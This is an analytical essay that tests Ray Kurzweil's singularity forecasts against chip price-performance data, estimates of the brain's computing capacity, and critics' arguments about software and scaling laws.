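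Kelly's essay includes a version of Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended. Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's argument but noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he continued the line to the previous month. If the trend had held, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

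This happens because both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis gives an event's distance from the present, T, and the vertical axis gives the time to the next event, Δt. The points lie roughly along

Δt = c · T

where c is a constant. Drum's figures, a gap of one week at a distance of one month, make c about a quarter. An event 10,000 years ago is then followed by one 7,500 years ago, then one about 5,600 years ago, and so on. Each distance is three quarters of the last, so the distances never reach zero, and infinitely many events must fit in before the present. This is finite-time growth, which Kurzweil says he does not predict. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the chart has the same hyperbolic shape as the curve Kurzweil uses a few pages later to illustrate a mathematical singularity.

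Kelly describes the straight line as exponential growth, but an exponential is straight only on a linear time axis, and this chart's time axis is logarithmic. His objection still applies to the date, because the line reaches infinity at whatever moment the chart treats as the present. If that moment were 2045 instead of 2005, the time since an event 10,000 years ago would change by only 0.4 percent, too little to see. A reader could distinguish the two dates only by events from the last century or so, where the choice of milestones matters most.

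Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension because he holds that a forecaster may extend a line only on a linear time axis. In an email that Washington Monthly published, he added that a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot extend into the future. He is right, but this means the "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't predict a date. It shows only that milestones have come closer together, and that pattern depends on which milestones were chosen. The dates have to come from the price of computation and an engineering argument that new technologies will keep it falling.

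Kurzweil also replied to Kelly that smooth growth transforms the world once it reaches a certain level. But the curve does not show what that level is, and Kurzweil identified it for the Arpanet only after the transformation had happened.

This is much harder to do in advance, as one of Lanier's examples shows. In 1966 Time magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work, and each would receive a comfortable income by mail. Productivity kept growing exponentially, as the prediction assumed, but people still had to work. Lanier suggests several reasons, including rising inequality and a work ethic built into law and habit.

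### Computation per dollar since 2001

*Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, combines the sales, prices and peak speeds of 24 AI chips to measure how much computing power buyers get for their money. It counts bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and counting bits keeps a chip from appearing better just because it uses them. In constant 2025 dollars, an average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years.

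Multiplying this by 1,000 dollars and dividing by the number of bits allows a comparison with Kurzweil's formula. Neural networks commonly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

| Calculations per second per $1,000 | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Average AI chip sold, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Average AI chip sold, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | – | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |

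With 8-bit numbers, the average chip was about 150 times below the formula in early 2023 and almost 600 times below it at the end of 2025. By then, the average chip had reached the level that the formula gives for 2017. Even Google's TPU v6e was more than 200 times below the formula, and the price used makes it look better than it should, since Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Adjusting for inflation since Kurzweil wrote would change these gaps by less than a factor of two.

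Kurzweil's allowance for neural networks could narrow the gap. If we treat the chips' operations as conventional and divide the formula's result by 100, his minimum estimate of the saving, the average chip falls short by a factor of only about six, or roughly two years. But this is generous, because AI chips are specialised for neural-network arithmetic and 8-bit operations are already the less demanding kind, so the allowance counts much of the same saving twice.

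The growth rate is a larger problem for the formula than the level. The formula predicts a tenfold improvement over these three years, but the chips improved 2.5-fold. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the double exponential against such measurements. It argues that a short record covers only one paradigm, which will follow an S-curve, and that the next paradigm will return growth to the longer trend. It projected a roughly 1,000-fold improvement in price-performance by 2030, compared with tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

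Longer comparisons give much the same rate of improvement in price-performance as Epoch AI's full three years of data. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that started selling in 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 was in 2016, which also works out at 49 percent a year. The longer comparisons matter because short records can mislead. In Epoch AI's data, price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. If the 49 percent rate continues, price-performance will improve about sixteenfold between 2023 and 2030.

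Kurzweil's own figures also show steady growth. In his 2024 book, he reports that price-performance improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every 18 months. His figures since 2005 give one every 16 months, and Epoch AI's give one every 20. Because the methods differ, these small gaps don't show a slowdown. But the formula requires the doubling time to shrink to less than a year, and there is no sign of that. Half a century of data supports the first part of the premise, that the growth is exponential, and counts against the second level of growth that Kurzweil added.

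This difference has a large effect on the later dates. In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil projected that 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10²⁶ in 2049. If we start from the average chip at the end of 2025, using 8-bit numbers, and assume 49 percent annual growth, the dates become about 2036 and the 2090s. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent, puts the second date between about 2080 and 2115.

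### Better chips and more money

Other measurements of computing are much closer to Kurzweil's forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is faster than the formula, but it measures computation per model, and developers have been spending much more on each one. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.4. Training computation has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, which at these rates reflects about a 1,300-fold increase in spending per model and an eightfold increase in computation per dollar.

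Chip sales show the same two sources of growth. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures for each year.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (2023 = 1) | Total performance sold (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.3 | 12 |

In 2024 almost all the growth came from higher spending. In 2025 spending rose by 63 percent while performance per dollar rose by 91 percent, so better chips contributed more.

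Kurzweil's law allows for growing investment, since people put more into a technology as it becomes more useful. But in the 2001 essay, he calls the resources behind an evolutionary process "relatively unbounded" and lists only two: the growing order of the process itself, which supplies better tools, and the variety of the environment, which supplies new options. He does not list capital or electricity. He does consider the limit that matter and energy place on computation in principle, but expects it to become relevant only in a couple of centuries.

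Money will run short long before that. If spending on AI chips kept growing by 63 percent a year, it would pass 1 trillion dollars in 2029 and exceed the world's present output, a little over 100 trillion dollars, before 2040. Growth in spending must therefore slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, probably well before then. Growth in the total performance of AI chips sold has already slowed, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

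Power and construction also limit growth. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and that a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a 2.5-fold increase in a little over a year, a period in which training computation would grow more than sixfold on its current trend. Developers can close the gap by training for longer or across several sites, but that takes more money and electricity. Epoch AI expects the present trends to last through 2030.

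A price-performance curve may not show these limits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), like Epoch AI's series, counts only the purchase price of the chips and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Chips could keep getting cheaper per calculation while a power shortage kept people from using many more of them.

No comparable calculation shows when chips must stop improving, but some sources of improvement can't be repeated for long. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chips' speed on 16-bit numbers grew 36 percent a year, and that new number formats added further gains. Halving the number of bits can roughly double the operations per second, but 8 bits can be halved only three times before a single bit is left. Nvidia could also improve price-performance by cutting its prices,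 without any advance in engineering, but it can give up its profit margin only once.

After that, progress depends on the hardware itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and that stacking them in three dimensions helps only up to a point because most would have to stay switched off to limit energy use. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which better engineering cannot reduce. Reversible computing avoids some of that erasure but needs more operations and more space.

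Kurzweil's candidates for the sixth paradigm also included carbon nanotubes and optical computing. Yet the chips in Epoch AI's data are still silicon integrated circuits, and Rahman attributes their progress to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design. The fifth paradigm has outlasted the 2019 limit Kurzweil gave it, which is good for the trend so far. But he relies on a sixth paradigm for the decades up to 2045, and the change to it has not yet happened.

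If spending stopped growing while chips kept improving at 49 percent a year, the total performance sold each year would grow about 1.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold. At that rate, training computation would take 23 years to repeat its 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

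## How much computing power a brain has

Kurzweil's second premise is that a brain has a definite computing capacity, so the price curve can be used to predict when hardware that matches it will be cheap. No instrument measures this capacity, so researchers have to estimate it by deciding which events in the brain count as calculations. Their estimates range from about 10¹³ to more than 10²² calculations per second.

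### Counting connections

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The connections are synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next. The 200 is a maximum rate, and it matches the five-millisecond reset time in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which would limit a synapse to 200 signals a second. Most synapses carry far fewer. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain's synapses carry between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second in total, which corresponds to about 2 or 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons that fire between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That total is 30 to 1,100 times lower than Kurzweil's, even though it assumes more synapses than he does.

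His figure could also be too low, because he counts each signal as a single calculation. Neurons receive signals on branches called dendrites, which combine them in complicated ways. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil allows about a thousand calculations per signal to reproduce these effects, and arrives at 10¹⁹ calculations per second. So the same count of neurons and synapses can give a result a thousand times higher or lower, depending on how often the synapses carry signals and how much of their behaviour matters.

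### Scaling up from one region

Kurzweil used a different method for his main estimate in 2005. He looked for programs that already did the job of one part of the brain and scaled up their computing needs to the whole brain.

The best-known example is Moravec's. Part of the retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec judged that a program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching this tissue would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil adds an estimate from software that locates sounds and one from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a brain region that coordinates movement.

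| Region | Calculations per second for the region | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10⁹ | weight (× 75,000) | 10¹⁴ |
| Hearing, locating sounds | 10¹¹ | neurons (× 1,000) | 10¹⁴ |
| Cerebellum, 10,000 neurons | 10⁸ | neurons (× 10 million) | 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil then used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. In his reply to Kelly, he gave the range as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and stressed that it covered only the hardware.

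Kurzweil takes the agreement between these three estimates as a sign that they are about right, but all three are based on the assumption that the rest of the brain works like the regions engineers understood first. If planning or language needs much more computation per neuron than hearing does, all three estimates are too low even though they agree.

The estimate also depends on whether it is scaled up by volume or by number of neurons. The cerebellum has about three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book. At 10,000 calculations per second per neuron, the cerebellum would need about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Scaling that up by volume, much as Moravec scaled the retina by weight, gives 7.5 × 10¹⁵ for the brain. Kurzweil scales by neurons and gets 10¹⁵.

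### The lower figure of 2024

According to the same review, Kurzweil's 2024 book puts the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. There are reasonable grounds for the lower figure. It matches Moravec's number, and the 2001 multiplication gives the same result if each synapse carries an average of one signal per second instead of 200, a rate within the range AI Impacts uses.

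Whether the forecast is on schedule also depends heavily on which estimate is used. Kurzweil says in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that the latest machine on his chart performs 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. For $1,000 that is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, just above the new estimate. In 2001 he had expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ around 2023, about 150 times as much. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, as in his recent data, $1,000 of hardware would reach that older threshold around 2033.

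In the same interview, Kurzweil says he figured that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second", which is only 10¹². He had just quoted figures per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000.

### What counts as doing what the brain does

The estimates disagree partly because their unit, the calculation, is not well defined. The reviewer, who spent much of his career making code run faster, calls it "a pretty slippery item". On an older computer, moving a number might take one clock cycle, while adding two numbers might take six. Moravec counted instructions, while other researchers count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. But such differences can't explain gaps of many powers of ten.

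Those gaps come from different assumptions about what the machine has to reproduce. A person with pen and paper needs about 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Measured this way, a brain performs 0.002 calculations per second, which is slower than a desk calculator from the 1940s. Reproducing the activity of the person's neurons during those 500 seconds would take vastly more computation to get the same answer.

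Most of Kurzweil's estimates are for what he calls functional equivalence, where a program does the same job as a brain region by whatever method needs the least computation. He gives the higher figure of 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's memories and personality, which may require simulating individual synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out this second task in detail in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of an individual brain on a computer. Their estimates rise with the level of detail:

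- 10¹⁵ calculations per second to model groups of neurons
- 10¹⁸ to model each neuron as a unit that fires or stays silent
- 10²² to model the electrical currents inside each neuron
- 10⁴³ to model the random movements of individual molecules

Participants at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail somewhere from the second level to the one just above the third. That upper level includes the cell's chemistry and needs about 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second.

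In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked instead how much computation is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, even if the machine's inner workings don't resemble a brain's. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method, modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. Another scaled up from brain regions that programs can imitate, as Moravec did, and a third was based on how much information the brain moves around.

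His remaining method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the same limit applies to operations. Sandberg and Bostrom's molecular simulation would need more than 10²¹ times as many operations per second, because a computer has to calculate every movement of the molecules, while real molecules move without any calculation.

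In the summary published by his employer, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith writes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 percent. His answer is therefore compatible with all of Kurzweil's functional estimates, but his uncertainty extends six powers of ten above 10¹⁵.

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on how many of a neuron's internal processes contribute to thought, which counting cells can't settle. Kurzweil argues that most of a neuron's complexity only keeps the cell alive. That is probably true of much of the chemistry, but proteins inside the neuron also change the strength of its synapses, which is part of how it learns. A program may be able to learn equally well with much less computation than simulating those proteins would take.

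### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil has a good answer to all this uncertainty. If price-performance doubles every T years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor f moves the hardware date by

T × log₂(f)

where log₂(f) is the number of doublings needed to grow by a factor f. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two. The table adds the 49 percent annual growth that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, and the delays Kurzweil himself gives in the 2005 book.

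| Error in the estimate | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | 49 percent a year | Kurzweil (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 5.8 years | – |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 20 years | 17 years | 8 years |
| 1 million times | 20 years | 40 years | 35 years | 15 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 years | 60 years | 52 years | 21 years |

Kurzweil's delays are short because he assumes that growth keeps speeding up. It has not, and at the measured rate the delays are more than twice as long. He is still right that a tenfold error hardly matters to a forecast covering several decades. But replacing his 2024 figure with the 10²² needed for a detailed emulation delays the date by 46 years, to well past 2045.

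These shifts change only the date of the hardware, and would not help if operations per second is the wrong measure of a brain.

### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers have passed all of Kurzweil's functional thresholds. The supercomputer dates below use the linear-algebra test behind the TOP500 ranking. The dates for $1,000 of computing power start from the average AI chip at the end of 2025, using 8-bit numbers, and assume growth of 49 percent a year.

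| Estimate of a brain | Calculations per second | Fastest supercomputer | $1,000 of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Kurzweil (2024) | 10¹⁴ | 2005 | by 2025 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 | 2037 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2022 | 2047 |

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecasts were good. In 2001 he expected 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, a level supercomputers reached three years later than that. In 2005 he expected 10¹⁶ early in the next decade, which was correct. His forecasts for cheap machines were worse. His 2001 model gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain, but he wrote in the essay that it would happen around 2020. He repeated 2020 in the 2005 book, arguing that specialised chips and idle computers on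 the internet would speed up progress. The specialised chips did arrive, and the table already includes their advantage.

Computers did not suddenly gain human abilities on any of these dates. In 2005 a robot car from Stanford drove itself across 132 miles of desert. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but no computer could hold an open-ended conversation, whatever its speed. The next year, a neural network called AlexNet recognized objects in photographs much more accurately than earlier programs had. Its developers trained it on two video-game graphics cards, which together performed about 3 × 10¹² calculations per second, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's threshold at the time.

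By 2023, when $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second on Kurzweil's chart, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could write essays and pass bar exams, but it ran on machines that cost far more than $1,000. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the cheap hardware. He counted that decade from when a $1,000 machine would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which still has not happened. Supercomputers have reached that level, and AI made great progress in the decade or so after they did.

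The largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, can perform about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. That is more than the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thought was very probably enough to match one brain. For a company that can afford such a site, computing speed is probably no longer the obstacle to matching a single person.

### Memory, learning and the program

Operations per second measure how fast a computer can calculate, but not how fast it can move the data it needs. AI Impacts therefore used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. In 2015 it found that the brain's rate was up to ten times that of existing supercomputers, although the fastest of these could already perform more than three times the 10¹⁶ calculations per second in Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. AI Impacts put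 the cost of matching the brain's communication at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and expected it to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

A current chip has the same imbalance. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, enough for twenty brains by Kurzweil's 2024 figure, but its memory holds only 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,250 of these chips.

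Kurzweil made a separate estimate for memory in 2005. He assumed that an expert masters about 100,000 patterns, that these are 1 percent of what the person knows, and that each takes a million bits. This gives 10¹³ bits, which would fit on 16 of the chips. Storing the state of every synapse takes 10¹⁸ bits by his count, so simulating the brain in detail, rather than reproducing only its function, increases the memory needed by an even larger factor than the calculation.

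A rate per second also leaves out how long a brain takes to learn. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A machine with the brain's capacity would need thirty years to do the same computation, and a machine that finished in three months would need 120 times that capacity. Kurzweil can answer that only one machine has to learn, since the others can copy the result.

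OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the largest known training runs since then have used more than a thousand times as many. By Carlsmith's figure, that is at least 300 human lifetimes of brain computation. This may mean that current methods learn less from each operation than a brain does, although the models also read far more than any person could.

A newborn's brain already has structure that evolution developed through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Repeating that search would take far more computation than any lifetime of learning. Kurzweil expects engineers to avoid this by studying the brain itself, whose design he thinks is fairly simple because the genome is small.

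Even the hardware estimate depends on the software. Moravec's figure of a hundred instructions per detection describes a robot's vision software as much as a retina, and better software would need fewer. Language models now allow a similar calculation for language. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses each about once for every word or piece of a word, performing two operations each time. At the speed of ordinary speech, that comes to about 10¹² operations per second. To scale this figure up to a whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina, someone would have to estimate what fraction of the brain GPT-3 replaces.

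## Why enough hardware does not give intelligence by itself

Kurzweil has never argued that speed alone would make a computer intelligent. In the 2001 essay, he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and in a talk for the website Edge he said that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". By 2005, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, he was calling the software "even more critical" than the hardware. He and his critics disagree about where that software will come from and whether anyone can predict when it will arrive.

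Kurzweil had two routes to intelligent software in mind. The one he found most compelling was to scan the human brain, work out the methods each region uses, and rebuild them in software. The other, described in a single paragraph of the 2001 essay, used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. They would learn to understand language and then read "all of the world's literature". This second route is much closer to what happened, but most of the debate was about copying the brain.

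### Slow programs on fast machines

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, argued that somebody would have to write the software that gets the process going, and that humans "have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He also described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as chips get faster. His laptop from ten years earlier took about an hour to index its files for searching, but his new, far more powerful one had to run overnight to do the same job.

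Part of the reason is mathematical. If a program compares every item in a collection with every other, n items take about n² steps. When the collection and the processor's speed both grow 1,000-fold, the work grows a millionfold, so the program takes 1,000 times as long. Lanier's other reasons were more practical. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and large programs were full of old code that broke when anyone changed something nearby.

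In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. In 1985, speech recognition software cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that software had got worse, though faster chips also contributed to the improvement.

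In the same reply, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, programmers would become about 25 times as productive between 2001 and 2029, while processor price-performance would improve about 270-million-fold. If people had to write human-level intelligence line by line, its arrival date would depend on the slower growth in programmers' productivity. To avoid this limit, Kurzweil proposed using methods such as neural networks, which can develop complex behaviour that their designers never specified, though he warned that these were no easy short cut.

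The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, also thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the software objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

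In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next problem becomes. Progress is also irregular. Neuroscientists discovered that synapses can strengthen for long periods and that the cortex is organised in columns, but nobody could have predicted from a growth curve when either discovery would come.

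Allen and Greaves argued that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows the brain's parts but not how they behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated for a wider audience. McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, had already objected that people could scan a brain without understanding it.

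Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, replied to McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He argued that engineers need not wait for neuroscience, because they could design a system of their own, have it learn language in virtual worlds, and let it modify its own code. This argument keeps Kurzweil's conclusion but drops his reason for the date, because better brain scans don't bring such a system any closer.

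Kurzweil's evidence was that brain research was growing exponentially too. Scanning resolution and the databases of results were both doubling about every year, and in an interview excerpted by Econlib, he said researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. His favourite example was Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, which locates and identifies sounds in real time. As the first stage of a speech recogniser, it helped pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also argued, in a passage reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, that what a region does is often simpler than the neurons it consists of. If so, an engineer can model the region without copying most of its anatomy.

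AI Impacts concluded that neither side had measured how fast understanding was growing or how far it had to go. We can measure the size of the largest nervous system with a complete wiring diagram. Biologists published the diagram for a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. The number of neurons therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, biologists would complete a diagram of the human brain's 86 billion neurons shortly after 2100. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the methods have improved greatly, but this rate is much slower than doubling every year. In 2001 Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain by the third decade of this century.

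Research on the fruit fly also gives Kurzweil's side some support. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation from the fly brain's wiring diagram and the type of chemical signal each neuron sends. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. So a map can reveal some of what a circuit does, even with crude models of the neurons. But after more than thirty years with the roundworm's much smaller diagram, researchers were still struggling to reproduce the animal's ordinary behaviour from it.

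In *Kurzweil responds*, a reply to Allen, Kurzweil (2011) cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000. Software can evidently improve faster than hardware. But everyone knew from the start what a solution to this problem would look like, so it was easy to tell whether a new algorithm was better.

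### How much the genome limits

Kurzweil also argues that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes. In a 2010 talk he used 50 million bytes, assigned half of them to the brain, and estimated that this half was equivalent to about a million lines of code.

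Describing all the connections in an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome contains. Kurzweil attributes the difference to learning and repetition. By his account, the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times.

The biologist PZ Myers called the premise "utterly false". His *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* argues that a genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, while the brain comes from billions of cells interacting as the body develops. One protein found in the brain, RHEB, is a chain of 184 amino acids, which Myers says Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Those bytes don't reveal what RHEB does, which biologists had to learn by changing the amounts of some proteins and measuring what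 happened to others. Myers wrote that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of the genome.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, only to use the genome to estimate how complicated the brain's design is. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, noted that the two men agreed that researchers would have to study the brain itself.

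But Myers (2010) also rejects the estimate. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he compares it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and then concluding that all the software that runs on it must be equally simple. The analogy only partly works, because software comes from outside the chip, while what enters a brain from outside is mostly experience, which Kurzweil counts separately. Myers adds that every neuron in the cortex is different and that the differences matter. But if these differences arise by chance as the brain grows, the design only has to allow for them, not specify each one. So Kurzweil is probably right that evolution did not have to specify very much.

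It doesn't follow that people could write the design in a million lines, because the length of a description depends on what reads it. A cell reads the genome and relies on physics and chemistry that the genome doesn't have to describe, whereas a programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or find something to replace it.

A short design can also be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, but someone guessing at random might need 10⁷⁷ attempts. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design. The size of the genome is a reason to think a fairly compact design for intelligence exists, but it does not show when anyone will find one.

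Myers had listed protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as an essential and unsolved first step. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It did not reveal everything those proteins do, so Myers was right that no computer would do that by 2020. But DeepMind made its predictions by training a neural network on shapes that biologists had already measured, not by simulating the physics of folding.

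### Learning from text

Most of the software behind today's AI came from training. A language model, for example, starts with billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. It processes a huge amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

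The model's error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right token. If p is one tenth, the error is 2.3, and if p is one fifth, it is 1.6.

Brain research did contribute ideas. The artificial neuron is a simplified version of a biological one, and designers of networks for recognising images borrowed from studies of how cats see. But this knowledge was old and general, and none of it came from high-resolution scans. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017.

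Kurzweil's genome argument has aged better than his forecast about scanning. The code OpenAI published to define GPT-2 is a few hundred lines long. GPT-3 has nearly the same design, and its trained parameters take up about 350 billion bytes. So a short program can acquire enormous complexity by learning. But the program relies on a great deal of other code to turn it into instructions for a chip, much as the genome relies on the cell.

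By 2020 researchers could predict how much a language model would gain from more computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that its error fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computation spent on training. A common way to write such a scaling law is

L = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are constants measured by experiment. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, a · C^(−b), is the reducible error.

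Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without E and found a b of 0.05. At that value, ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included E in its fit, which implies a b of about 0.15. The table compares the two values.

| Increase in computation | Reducible error left if b = 0.05 | Reducible error left if b = 0.15 |
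|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 63% | 25% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 13% |

With b at 0.05, halving the reducible error takes 20 doublings of computation. Training computation has recently doubled every 5.2 months, and at that pace 20 doublings would take less than nine years. If developers kept spending per model fixed and relied on the measured growth in price-performance, they would take 35 years. Exponential growth in computation therefore reduces error steadily but slowly.

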